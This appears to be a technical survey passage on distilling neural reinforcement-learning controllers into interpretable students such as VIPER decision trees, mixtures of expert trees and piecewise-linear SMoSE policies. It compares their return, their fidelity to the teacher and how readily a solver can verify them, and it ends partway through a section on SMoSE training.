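# Mixtures of experts, soft trees and hierarchical programs as distillation targets for neural controllers

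## Distilling a neural controller, and why a plain decision tree can fall short

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into commands for it. A drone's controller, for example, reads tilt and speed and sets the rotors. In a neural controller, the rule is a neural network, which turns sensor readings into an action through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. The weights usually come from reinforcement learning, in which a training program lets the network act in a simulator, scores each step with a reward, and adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. Such networks can control walking and landing and play games at a level that hand-written rules seldom reach. But the rule is encoded in thousands or millions of weights, so nobody can read it.

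Distillation uses an ordinary learning algorithm to fit a simpler model, the student, to the choices of a trained network, the teacher. The finished student, also called a surrogate, can serve as an explanation of the network or replace it as the controller. Engineers distill a network partly to read its control rule, so they can find mistakes or satisfy a regulator, and partly to prove properties of the rule, which is much easier for a small structured model than for a network. The most common surrogate is a decision tree. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 34 works that build a surrogate of a controller, 17 of which use a tree.

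A decision tree is a set of nested if-then tests. A state enters at the top, each test sends it left or right, and the leaf it reaches holds an action. In an axis-aligned tree, each test compares one input variable with a threshold, such as "is the pole's angle below 0.02?". In an oblique tree, each test compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, as in w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ > t. In this section, "plain tree" means an axis-aligned tree with one fixed action at each leaf.

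### What a verifier proves

Verifying a controller means proving that a property holds for every state in a given set. The set is usually infinite, so testing can only sample it.

A one-step property is a claim about the controller's output for a given set of inputs. For a car's cruise controller, "whenever the gap ahead is below ten metres and closing, the command is to brake" is a one-step property, and proving it doesn't require a model of how the car moves. Robustness is also a one-step property. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) defines a controller as robust at a state if it picks the same action at every state within a distance ε of that state.

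A closed-loop property is a claim about how the controller and the physical system behave together over time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives the example of a car that must keep a safe distance over some time horizon. The controller could always follow the braking rule above and the car could still crash, because braking at ten metres is too late at motorway speed. The usual check, as *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes it, starts from a set of initial states and computes, step by step through time, a region that contains every state the system could reach. The property holds if that region never touches the unsafe states. An overlap may be a false alarm, since the region also contains states the system cannot reach. *Closing the Loop* (2026) attributes the difficulty of verification to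 the interaction between the network and the dynamics, especially when the dynamics are nonlinear.

A plain tree removes part of that difficulty because its action is constant within each leaf, so the verifier never has to approximate a network. Bastani and colleagues proved both kinds of property for small trees.

### Fitting the student: DAgger and VIPER

The obvious way to copy a teacher is to run it, record each state with the action it chose, and fit the student to those pairs. This is called behaviour cloning. The training data covers only states that the teacher visits, so once the student makes a mistake, it may land somewhere unfamiliar, make another, and drift further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the student errs on a share ε of the teacher's states, its total loss over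 T steps can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε, where the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. With 1,000 steps and one error in a thousand, T²ε is 1,000, the largest total loss possible over that many steps.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects data where the student actually goes:

1. Run the teacher for some episodes, record its states and actions, and fit a first student.
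2. Run the student. Its mistakes carry it into states that the teacher would have avoided.
3. Have the teacher label each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, refit the student on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the procedure keeps the student that performs best in validation. Ross and colleagues also let the teacher choose some of the actions during data collection, but report that the simple version, with the teacher in control only during the first round, often works best.

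With enough rounds, the excess cost of the best student falls to about uTε′ plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards, and ε′ is the error of the best model in the student's class on the states the loop collected. If no tree of the permitted size can match the teacher, ε′ stays high however long the loop runs. The proof also assumes a convex loss, which trees do not have, so DAgger is a heuristic for them, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge.

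The quantity u can also be large. In cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart must balance a pole, one wrong push at the wrong moment forfeits all the remaining reward, while most other pushes hardly matter. Plain DAgger counts the two mistakes alike. VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, keeps the loop and changes the refitting step. It draws training states with probability proportional to their importance,

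I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a),

where the maximum and minimum run over the actions a, and Q(s,a) is the return the teacher can expect after taking action a in state s and then carrying on as usual. (The original formula has the teacher's value V(s) in place of the maximum; for a teacher that always takes its best action, the two are equal.) When the pole stands upright, both pushes have nearly the same Q and the state rarely enters the sample. When the pole is about to fall, the difference is large and the state enters often. A standard tree-growing algorithm, CART, then fits a tree to the sample. If the teacher has no Q-function, VIPER substitutes the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives each action.

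VIPER can produce much smaller trees than DAgger. On a version of the Atari game Pong with seven input variables, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

VIPER's loop, which runs the student to collect data, matters as well as its weighting. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) ran VIPER on Pong with trees of size 80 and only the teacher's episodes as data, and the score fell to −7.6. Their method also used only the teacher's episodes, but it penalized each action by the return it would lose, whereas VIPER only marks an action as right or wrong. It did about as well as VIPER with the loop, so running the student is not the only way to avoid the drop in score. For continuous actions, however, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning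 when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when the dynamics may be unstable, no procedure that learns only from the teacher's episodes can avoid errors that grow exponentially with episode length.

### Return, fidelity and recovered return

Return is the total reward a controller collects in an episode, and published figures are averages over many episodes. Fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate picks the teacher's action. For continuous actions, where exact agreement is rare, it is a measure of how close the two actions are, such as the mean squared difference. Recovered return places the surrogate on a scale from random play to the teacher:

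recovered return = (surrogate return − random return) / (teacher return − random return).

In an invented landing task, the teacher earns 250, random actions earn −200 and the student earns 70. Recovered return is (70 + 200) / (250 + 200) = 270/450 = 0.6. The raw ratio, 70/250 = 0.28, makes the student look much worse than it is. Raw ratios also become meaningless when returns are negative. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), for example, reports one linear surrogate at −1,471% of its teacher's return. But some studies don't report a random return, and for those only the raw ratio is available.

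A policy with higher fidelity to its teacher can earn a lower return, as an example from Bastani and colleagues shows. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The teacher walks left and, one cell before the end, turns down to collect a reward of T. A policy that always walks left disagrees with the teacher only at that turn, but it earns no reward. A policy that always walks right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, yet it collects a reward less than one point below T at the other end. The always-left policy still has much higher fidelity.

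On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Qian and colleagues distilled a weak teacher into a decision tree and into a logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs. The tree agreed with the teacher on 78.0% of states but achieved 45.6% of the teacher's return. The regression agreed on 73.0% of states and achieved 198.4% of the return, so some of its disagreements were evidently improvements. Fidelity also depends on which states it is measured on, since a student can match the teacher closely on the states the teacher visits but poorly on those the student reaches by itself.

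Fidelity is still useful. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) found that fidelity and return went together. Its rule lists agreed with the teacher on more than 95% of states in cart-pole and Acrobot (a two-link pendulum that must swing itself up), but levelled off near 78% on LunarLander, where a gap in return also remained. Return matters most if the surrogate will run the machine. If the surrogate is meant to explain a network that stays in control, low fidelity makes it a poor explanation even when its return is high.

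### Where a plain tree loses return

On easy tasks, a plain tree often loses almost no performance. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled ten ready-made neural controllers into trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Five of their results show the pattern; the last two tasks are simulated running and walking robots.

| Task | Teacher return | Tree return | Tree as share of teacher |
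|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 | 98% |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 | 100% |
| LunarLander (continuous) | 262 | 236 | 90% |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 | 56% |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 | 46% |

Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on leaves causes the shortfall. An older result supports this. Bastani and colleagues copied a half-cheetah controller with a return of 4,189 into a tree that earned 4,014, but the tree had 9,757 nodes. The teacher in that work was much weaker, and perhaps easier to copy, so the comparison is only rough. Still, it suggests that the shortfall depends on the size of the tree. A tree with enough leaves can approximate nearly any rule that depends only on the current state, but it would be too large for a person to read.

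Three features of control tasks drive up the number of leaves, or defeat the tree whatever its size.

A slanted decision boundary is the simplest case in which a plain decision tree can fall short. Whether to push a cart left or right to balance a pole depends on the pole's angle and angular velocity together, so the boundary between the two actions runs diagonally across the plane of those variables. An axis-aligned tree tests one variable at a time and can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. On a unit square, a staircase of n equal steps misclassifies at least 1/(4n) of the area, so reducing the error to 1% takes 25 steps and about 50 leaves. An oblique tree can test a weighted sum of the variables, so it needs only one test and two leaves. The staircase grows quickly as more variables enter the sum.

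A plain tree also loses smoothness when actions are continuous. A good controller varies a motor command gradually with the state, but a plain tree outputs one constant per leaf, so its command jumps whenever the state crosses a boundary between leaves.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, July 2026) shows both effects on a small scale. Al-Tamari and Kadour trained a network to balance a pole on a cart with a continuous force between −3 and 3, then copied it into a regression tree of depth 7, which has at most 128 leaves and so at most 128 force levels. Instead of using DAgger, they added noise to the teacher's actions so that it came close to failing, and recorded how it recovered. They also gave the tree an extra input, the pole's angle plus a constant times its angular velocity. A threshold on that input is a slanted boundary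 in the original variables, so they supplied by hand what an oblique tree would have to learn.

The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, as the teacher did. Since the reward is one point per step survived, its recovered return is 1. But its force chattered, switching direction rapidly where the network's commands were smooth. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this could cause severe wear on real hardware, and suggest a low-pass filter on the output. The return doesn't reflect the chatter because the reward has no penalty for rough actuation. They also describe the pole's bounded swinging as mathematical proof of stability, which is too strong, because a closed-loop proof would have to cover every starting state and 50 simulated episodes don't.

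Behaviour that depends on memory or phases is the hardest of the three. Saulières describes settings in which the agent receives only partial information about the state, and recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, are a common choice there. A plain tree uses only the current observation. Suppose a recurrent teacher, given identical sensor readings, turns left half the time and right half the time depending on what happened earlier. A plain tree can match the teacher on those readings at most half the time, however many leaves it has. A teacher without memory does not cause this problem, but its behaviour may still fall into phases, such as approach, brake and touch down. A tree can represent these only by testing for the phase near the top and growing a separate subtree for each, even where the subtrees share most of their logic.

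### The argument for richer surrogates

Each cause suggests a richer kind of student. The slanted boundaries suggest oblique tests or a mixture of several trees, the smooth actions suggest a linear rule in each region, and the phases suggest a program with modes and memory. The argument for using one of these richer students needs three premises.

1. The shortfall comes from the student's form.
2. A richer form can be fitted to the teacher and recovers the return.
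3. The richer form stays within reach of a verifier or a human reader.

The shortfall could have other sources. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, divide the gap between a teacher and its copy into error from imperfect search, error from too little data, and error that arises because the student's class does not contain the teacher's policy. Only the last comes from the student's form, and a better algorithm or more computation cannot remove it. A VIPER tree's low return is not enough by itself to tell which error caused it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that, on a 12-by-12 grid of ice with holes, small VIPER trees used part of their capacity to copy the teacher in places the tree never reached. A method that optimized trees directly for return found better ones when given enough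 running time. Some of the loss therefore came from imitation, and a more expressive student might have hidden that problem without fixing it.

Two kinds of experiment provide evidence on whether a richer model can be fitted and what it recovers, and they are easy to confuse. Some researchers distil a neural teacher into the richer model, while others train a model of the same form directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. When direct training succeeds, it shows that a model of that form can earn a high return. It does not show whether distillation would find such a model, and fidelity cannot be measured because there is no teacher to compare the model with.

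A formal verifier and a human reader have different limits on the trees they can handle. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) distills neural policies with 50 inputs into plain decision trees for a formal verifier. At depth 15, each tree has about 1,800 internal nodes. A person can follow a single path through 15 tests but cannot understand the whole tree. A tree with ten oblique tests over the same inputs would be far smaller, but each test could have up to 50 weights, so the tree would not obviously be easier to read or verify.

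## Mixtures of expert trees

A mixture of expert trees (MoËT) uses slanted boundaries only to choose which of several axis-aligned trees picks the action, whereas an oblique tree can use a slanted test at every node. Vasić, Petrović and colleagues (2022) proposed the model in *MoËT* as a student with better decision boundaries than a VIPER tree that is still suitable for verification.

### The gate and the experts

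The general idea dates from Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, who split a vowel-recognition task among several very simple networks. A mixture of experts has two parts. The experts are models that each compute an output for the same input x, and the gate gives each expert a weight that depends on x. Jacobs (2008), in *Mixtures-of-Experts*, writes the result as a weighted sum,

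output(x) = g₁(x)·μ₁(x) + … + g_E(x)·μ_E(x),

where E is the number of experts, μ_j(x) is the output of expert j, and the gate weights g_j(x) are never negative and add up to one. The gate first computes a linear score θ_j·x for each expert, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

g_j(x) = exp(θ_j·x) / (exp(θ₁·x) + … + exp(θ_E·x)).

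With two experts, the first expert's weight g₁ depends only on the difference d between the two scores and equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)). It is 0.5 at d = 0, 0.73 at d = 1 and 0.99 at d = 5. The boundary between the experts, where d = 0, is a straight line for two inputs and a flat surface for more, and it can lie at any angle. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993) explains that the direction of the weight difference θ₁ − θ₂ sets the boundary's angle and the size of that difference sets its sharpness. Multiplying all the gate's weights by ten leaves the boundary in place and makes the change from one expert to the other ten times as abrupt.

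When the actions are discrete, each expert assigns a probability to every action. The mixture averages these probabilities using the gate weights, and the controller takes the action with the highest average. In MoËT, each expert is a decision tree, and its probabilities come from the leaf that the state reaches.

### Fitting the trees and the gate together

The best gate depends on what each tree is good at, and the best trees depend on which states the gate sends them. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for such problems, alternates between the two. The usual experts learn by gradient descent, but a tree has no smooth parameters to adjust, so Vasić and colleagues changed the way the experts learn. The data are states x_i, each with the teacher's action y_i. The procedure has five steps:

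1. Set the gate's weights at random.
2. For each state i and expert j, compute the expert's responsibility, h_ij = g_j(x_i)·P_j(y_i|x_i) / Σ_k g_k(x_i)·P_k(y_i|x_i), where P_j(y_i|x_i) is the probability that tree j gives to the teacher's action.
3. Fit tree j to all the states, with weight h_ij on state i.
4. Move the gate's weights a small step so that the gate agrees better with the responsibilities.
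5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

The random start is necessary. If the gate initially weighted all experts equally everywhere, every tree would be identical, each responsibility would equal the gate weight, and the gate would never change.

*Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Brüggenjürgen, Schaaf and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to ordinary classification and gives a worked example of how responsibilities are calculated. For one data point, three experts have gate weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and they assign probabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct answer. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.70, 0.18 and 0.05, which add up to 0.93. Dividing by that total gives responsibilities of 0.753, 0.194 and 0.054. Compared with the gate weights, the most accurate expert's share rises slightly and the least accurate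 expert's share falls by almost half.

The responsibilities affect a tree in two places. To choose a split, CART measures how mixed the actions in a node are, usually with the Gini index G = 1 − Σ p_l², where p_l is the share of the node's states that have action l. MoËT replaces this count with a sum of responsibilities:

p̂_l = (sum of h_ij over the node's states with action l) / (sum of h_ij over all the node's states).

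Suppose a node of tree j contains two "left" states with responsibilities 0.9 and 0.8, and two "right" states with responsibilities 0.1 and 0.2. A plain count gives each action a share of one half and G = 0.5, the highest possible value for two actions, so CART would look for a split. With weighting, the share of "left" is 1.7/2.0 = 0.85, and G falls to 0.255. Splitting the node can therefore reduce G by less, because other experts have most of the responsibility for the two "right" states. The leaves also store the weighted shares as their action probabilities, which are used to compute the next round of responsibilities.

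The gate's step increases the sum of h_ij·log g_j(x_i) over all states and experts. Jordan and Jacobs derived its direction, which changes θ_j in proportion to the sum over states of (h_ij − g_j(x_i))·x_i. In the three-expert example, the differences h_ij − g_j(x_i) are about +0.053, −0.006 and −0.046, so the step gives the first expert more weight at that point and at similar ones.

Standard EM never lowers the likelihood of the data from one iteration to the next. MoËT loses that guarantee because a greedy tree learner chooses one split at a time and may return a worse tree than the one it replaces. Vasić and colleagues replaced CART with this whole procedure inside VIPER's loop, keeping the importance sampling and the data collection by the student. They ran 40 rounds of that loop for each student.

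### A diagonal in a grid

A small example shows what the gate adds. An agent starts somewhere in a square grid and has to leave by a door on the left or right side, losing 0.1 points per move. The best policy is to go left from every cell below the diagonal and right from every cell above it. Vasić and colleagues used this policy, rather than a neural network, as the teacher and fitted a VIPER tree and a mixture with two experts.

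On a 5-by-5 grid, the VIPER tree needed depth 3 and 9 nodes. The mixture needed one slanted line as its gate, 1.06x + 1.11y = 4, where x and y run from 0 to 4. Cells whose coordinates add up to 3 or less fall below the line, and the rest fall above it. Each expert is a tree of depth 0, which is a single leaf. One always goes left and the other always goes right. The mixture has 3 nodes, counting the gate as one.

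As the grid grows, the plain tree needs more steps in its staircase. For grid sizes from 5 to 10 it had 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 and 21 nodes, and its depth reached 5. The mixture stayed at 3 nodes throughout, and all of these models matched the teacher perfectly. Counting nodes slightly understates the mixture's size, since a slanted test holds more numbers than a plain one, but with two inputs the difference is trivial. An oblique tree with one test and two leaves would do equally well here, so the example supports slanted boundaries in general but gives no reason to prefer a gate with trees behind it.

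### Using one expert at a time

Averaging several trees makes a decision harder to follow and verify. Vasić and colleagues therefore defined a hard version, MoËT_h, in which the expert with the largest gate weight alone chooses the action. Training is the same.

The two versions can choose different actions. Suppose the gate gives one expert a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4. The first expert gives "left" a probability of 0.55, and the second gives it 0.1. The soft version computes 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.37 for "left" and goes right. MoËT_h uses only the first expert and goes left. Such cases are rare if training has made the gate sharp.

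The hard version matters most to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be satisfied. A softmax gate contains exponentials, which such solvers handle badly. But MoËT_h needs only the identity of the winning expert, and two steps remove the exponentials:

argmax_j [exp(θ_j·x) / Σ_k exp(θ_k·x)] = argmax_j exp(θ_j·x) = argmax_j θ_j·x.

The softmax denominator is the same for every expert and the exponential function is increasing, so the expert with the largest gate probability is the one with the largest score. Expert j acts exactly when θ_j·x is at least as large as every other score, which is a set of E − 1 linear inequalities. The gate divides the state space into at most E regions with flat sides, and the tree inside each region is a set of nested if-then tests, as in VIPER. This description of MoËT_h is exact, although MoËT_h may differ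 from the soft mixture it came from. In the soft mixture, the exponentials generally have to stay because the decision depends on a sum over experts.

Vasić and colleagues argue that hardening loses nothing, since training tends to assign each region to one expert anyway. Their results support this only in part. On Acrobot, soft mixtures beat the hard ones in both return and fidelity. The journal version also tests the models on three classification datasets, with similarly mixed results. In predicting fetal health, a single tree was 93.9% accurate, the hard mixture (MoËT_h) 95.0% and the soft mixture 95.5%, so the hard mixture kept most of the gain over a single tree. In predicting bad credit, the figures were 63.7%, 63.8% and 68.7%, so it kept almost none.

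### Return and fidelity on six tasks

Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) tested on five control tasks in an earlier version of the paper and added Pendulum in the journal version, reducing its continuous torque to three settings. To make the comparison with VIPER fair, they first raised the depth limit of its trees until more depth stopped helping. They then trained mixtures with various numbers of experts and depths, and compared the best models of each kind.

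The table shows the highest-return mixture on each task and its return when they ran it again. Where several models reached the maximum score, it shows the one with the highest fidelity.

| Task | Teacher return | Depth at which VIPER levels off | Best mixture | Return when selected | Return when run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 200.0 | 8 | 2 experts, depth 0, soft | 200.0 | 200.0 |
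| Acrobot | −68.6 | 15 | 16 experts, depth 0, soft | −68.7 | −70.7 |
| MountainCar | −105.3 | 12 | 6 experts, depth 1, hard | −96.8 | −99.8 |
| LunarLander | 190.9 | 20 | 7 experts, depth 0, hard | 261.9 | 248.0 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 30 | 16 experts, depth 21, soft | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pendulum | −158.1 | 20 | 2 experts, depth 12, hard | −120.3 | −177.0 |

(Three LunarLander mixtures have the same form. The 248.0 belongs to the one whose fidelity matches the selected model, and the other two earned less.)

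Saulières summarises the study as showing that MoËT_h outperforms VIPER in both fidelity and reward. That is true of many of the comparisons, but the tasks are a weak test of whether a mixture can recover return that a plain tree loses. On CartPole and Pong, VIPER also reached the maximum score, leaving nothing to recover. On MountainCar, a VIPER tree of depth 5 earned −97.5, better than the teacher, and −98.2 when run again, which beats the second run of the table's best mixture. On LunarLander, the best VIPER tree earned about 215, again more than the teacher. Acrobot seems to be the only task where plain trees fall short of the teacher and mixtures come closer, though the teacher still did slightly better than any mixture. The study did not test HalfCheetah or Walker2d, where Ringer and Tokic's trees lost about half the return. Those tasks have continuous actions, and MoËT as defined chooses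 from a fixed set of actions, so it would have the same problem with smooth commands as a plain tree.

The gain in fidelity is clearer. The best CartPole mixture agreed with its teacher on 99.8% of states, against about 97% for VIPER. Among the leading models on MountainCar, the best mixture reached 98.4% and the best VIPER tree 97.3%. Having more leaves probably doesn't explain the difference, because VIPER had stopped improving with depth. But high fidelity sometimes required very large models. The Pong mixture in the table reached about 90% with 16 trees of depth up to 21. On LunarLander the highest figure was 79%, from eight trees of depth up to 17.

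### What the trees contribute

On CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, the mixture with the highest return has experts of depth 0. Each expert is a single leaf that does not test the state, so all state-dependent decisions come from the gate.

CartPole is the simplest case. Vasić and colleagues show that one of their best hard mixtures is equivalent to a single rule:

push right if 2.18·(cart position) + 7.22·(cart velocity) + 20.64·(pole angle) + 25.33·(angular velocity) > −1, otherwise push left.

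With the cart centred and everything at rest, a pole angle of −0.05 radians gives −1.03, so the controller pushes the cart left, under the leaning pole. This controller is linear, which makes it equivalent to an oblique tree with one test. It is an excellent surrogate because it is easy to read. It confirms that one slanted boundary can replace a CartPole tree of depth 6 without losing return, but it is not evidence for mixtures of trees.

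The LunarLander model is less readable. It computes seven linear scores, each from eight inputs and a constant, and takes the fixed action attached to the highest score. This gives the gate 63 weights. A reader could check the arithmetic for one state but would struggle to say what the controller does in general.

The trees do matter on LunarLander, where deeper experts raised fidelity from 55–67% to 74–79%. Experts of depth 4 or 5 also did well on MountainCar. Measuring what the combination of gate and trees adds would require comparing it with an oblique tree of similar size, or with a VIPER tree that receives a few slanted inputs, such as the one Al-Tamari and Kadour built by hand. Vasić and colleagues compare their control policies only with VIPER trees on the original inputs. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* includes a control of this type for its own method. On DoorKey, a grid task,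 it fits the same tree learners once to absolute coordinates and once to the positions of objects relative to the agent, which separates the effect of the inputs from that of the learning algorithm.

### Students that beat their teacher

On LunarLander the best mixture outperformed its teacher, earning 262 to the teacher's 191, rather than merely recovering the teacher's return. Its recovered return would be above 1 whatever random play earns. But the mixture agreed with the teacher on only 55% of states, so it would explain the network poorly.

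One reason is that the teacher was mediocre, since the task counts as solved at 200 points. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) also describes tree-based students that outperformed a weak teacher, in this case a network whose training had not fully converged. It suggests that the network still chose partly at random among similar actions, while the students always chose the same one, and that filtering out calm states let the students focus on the decisions that mattered. Randomness is less likely to explain the LunarLander result, because the teacher there was a Q-network, which normally takes the action with the highest estimated value.

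Selection is a more likely explanation there. VIPER's loop produces 40 students by imitating the teacher and keeps the one with the highest return in the simulator. Vasić and colleagues then selected again among many finished models. On LunarLander they tried two to eight experts and depths from 0 to 20, which allows 147 combinations, and they also varied the learning rate and the number of training rounds. VIPER also had a large search, with at least ten trees at each depth. Each score was an average over 100 episodes, and the highest of many noisy averages is usually partly due to luck.

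The second round of 100 episodes shows how much of the ten leading LunarLander mixtures' scores was luck. Six of them had trees of depth up to 17 and copied the teacher most closely. They averaged 220 points when selected and 188 when run again, which is almost exactly the teacher's level. The other four had experts of depth 0 or 3 and copied the teacher loosely. They averaged 249 points and then 244, so their advantage over the teacher was real.

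In the second run on Pendulum, the return of the best of the five leading mixtures fell from −120 to −177, making it the worst of the five, while the return of the worst rose from −170 to −130, making it the best. Vasić and colleagues call the Pendulum results inconclusive for this reason. On the other tasks, most of the leading models remained among the leaders, and the mixtures still beat VIPER in most comparisons.

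### Proving a property of the CartPole mixtures

Vasić and colleagues used the Z3 solver to verify MoËT_h policies on one task, CartPole. They checked that the pole's angle stays within a limit from every starting state in a given set, the same property Bastani and colleagues had used for VIPER trees. The full property covers all future time and nonlinear physics. Like Bastani and colleagues, they checked only ten time steps and used a linear approximation of the physics. The formula given to Z3 combines the policy, the approximate dynamics and the condition that the pole's angle exceeds the limit at some step. If nothing satisfies the formula, no counterexample exists, so the simplified property holds.

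All the mixtures tested passed. With two experts, a proof took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds on a laptop processor. With eight experts, it took up to 336 seconds. Deeper trees noticeably slowed the proofs when there were few experts, but depth mattered less as the number of experts grew.

The formula's structure makes this growth plausible. With two experts, it compares one pair of scores at each step, and with eight it compares up to 28 pairs. The winning expert can also change from step to step, so ten steps allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of winners with two experts and 8¹⁰, or about a billion, with eight. A solver can rule out most of these sequences without examining each one, but it has more to rule out with eight experts.

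These proofs are closed-loop, but they cover only 10 steps of a 200-step episode and apply to a simplified pole. They also give little indication of how hard it is to verify a mixture that a task needs, because a single inequality was enough for CartPole and the eight-expert models were larger than necessary. We can't infer from them how long Z3 would take on the LunarLander mixtures, which have twice as many inputs and much more complicated dynamics.

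Vasić and colleagues point out that the same translation can also be used to check whether two mixtures are equivalent, to find inputs on which they differ, or to find the smallest change to an input that would change the action. These checks need only the policies and no model of the physics, so they avoid both simplifications. They would be useful for comparing a new version of a controller with the old one.

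### Smaller mixtures and other experts

Vasić and colleagues suggest that a person can follow a MoËT_h model if it has few inputs and its trees have a depth of 10 or less. That limit seems generous, since a tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues recommend much smaller models, with two to five experts and trees of depth 2, because people can hold only a few items in working memory. Their method always uses one tree per prediction, and it can restrict the gate to two inputs so that a reader can see all the gate's regions on a two-dimensional plot.

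They tested a mixture of three depth-2 trees on eight classification datasets. With the two-input gate, the mixture was more accurate on six of the datasets than any single tree of depth 2 to 4. On steel-plate defects it reached 68%, against 61% for a tree of depth 4. A single tree that matched the mixture's training accuracy on that data needed 39 nodes, compared with at most 21 across the mixture's three trees. The comparison favours the mixture somewhat, because they tuned its settings over 500 trials and left the single trees at their defaults. Restricting the gate to two inputs usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but on a car-quality dataset accuracy fell from 88% to 78%. They did not test control tasks, and they leave tests with human readers to future work.

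*A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) replaces the all-tree mixture with one that combines a tree, a linear classifier and a classifier with quadratic boundaries. On eight real datasets, its best accuracy was within about one percentage point of the all-tree mixture's. The largest gains came on artificial data where the quadratic expert handled every case, so they came from a better choice of model and not from mixing. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that when one expert handles nearly every case, a simpler model may be enough. One of their datasets contains states and actions from reinforcement learning, with four inputs and two actions. The tree expert handled every case in that dataset, and all the methods, including a large ensemble of trees, reached about 94% accuracy.

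Recent work on distilled controllers still mostly uses single trees. The tree baselines in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* are CART and VIPER. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* verifies one CART tree per agent, and at depth 20 each tree has about 4,200 internal nodes. *SMoSE*, from 2025, returns to mixtures for continuous control, with simple experts and a gate that activates one at a time. But it trains the mixture directly by reinforcement learning and uses distillation only afterwards, to turn the gate into decision trees.

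## Separate linear controllers for separate regions

The experts in *SMoSE* are linear rules instead of trees, so the whole model is a piecewise-linear controller. Such a controller divides the state space into regions and applies a different linear rule in each. Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, write it as

action(s) = θ_k·s if s lies in region ω_k, for k = 1, …, K,

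where θ_k holds one row of weights for each component of the action. Many versions add a constant to each rule. Inside a region the command varies smoothly with the state, unlike a plain tree's.

A neural network is also piecewise linear if its units output the larger of zero and a weighted sum, as most modern ones do, but it has far more regions. Wabartha and Pineau recorded a neural policy on Cheetah run, a simulated running task, and counted around 950 different linear rules in an episode of 1,000 steps. A useful surrogate must have only a handful of regions, which can come from a learned router, a tree or a safety proof.

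### Regions drawn by a router

SMoSE has eight experts. For each state, the router computes one linear score per expert, and the expert with the highest score alone sets the action. Each expert therefore acts in a single convex region with flat sides, as in MoËT_h. The logistic regression that Qian and colleagues fitted to a LunarLander policy divides the state space in the same way but assigns a fixed action to each region. In one of its scores, vertical velocity has a weight of 37.1 and no other input has a weight above 7.

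The equations in *SMoSE* omit the constant terms from the router's scores. Without these terms, every border between regions would pass through the origin and each region would be a cone, so multiplying all the inputs by ten would never change the choice of expert. The published parameter counts suggest that the software does include constants. Walker2d has 17 inputs and six motor torques, and its published count is 1,872. This matches a router with 8 × 18 weights and eight experts with 12 × 18 weights each, where 18 is the number of inputs plus a constant, and 12 covers the six torques and six noise levels used in exploration. The counts for the other five tasks fit the same formula. The deployed controller doesn't need the noise levels, which leaves 1,008 weights for a person to read.

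Training does not force neighbouring rules to agree at their border, so the action can jump there. *SMoSE* gives the largest weights for each expert in a policy trained on the Reacher task, in which a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. When the target is at (0.1, −0.1) and the fingertip is at (0.1, −0.055), Experts 2 and 8 tie for the highest score, at about 0.72. Expert 8 sets the two torques to about 0.36 and 0.20, while Expert 2 sets them to about −0.51 and −0.43, on a scale from −1 to 1. A tiny movement of the fingertip across this border would therefore reverse both torques. The smaller weights, which the paper omits, would change these numbers somewhat.

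Al-Tamari and Kadour's pole-balancing tree chattered for the same reason, though a controller with eight regions has far fewer borders to cross. Wabartha and Pineau found no stability problem in practice, although their policies also jump at borders.

### How SMoSE learns, and what it earns

SMoSE learns through soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards a policy for earning return and for staying somewhat random. The critic, which estimates the value of actions during training, remains a neural network. The router applies a softmax to the experts' scores, then keeps only the highest weight. Because each weight depends on every score, each update adjusts the scores of all the experts, including those that did not act.

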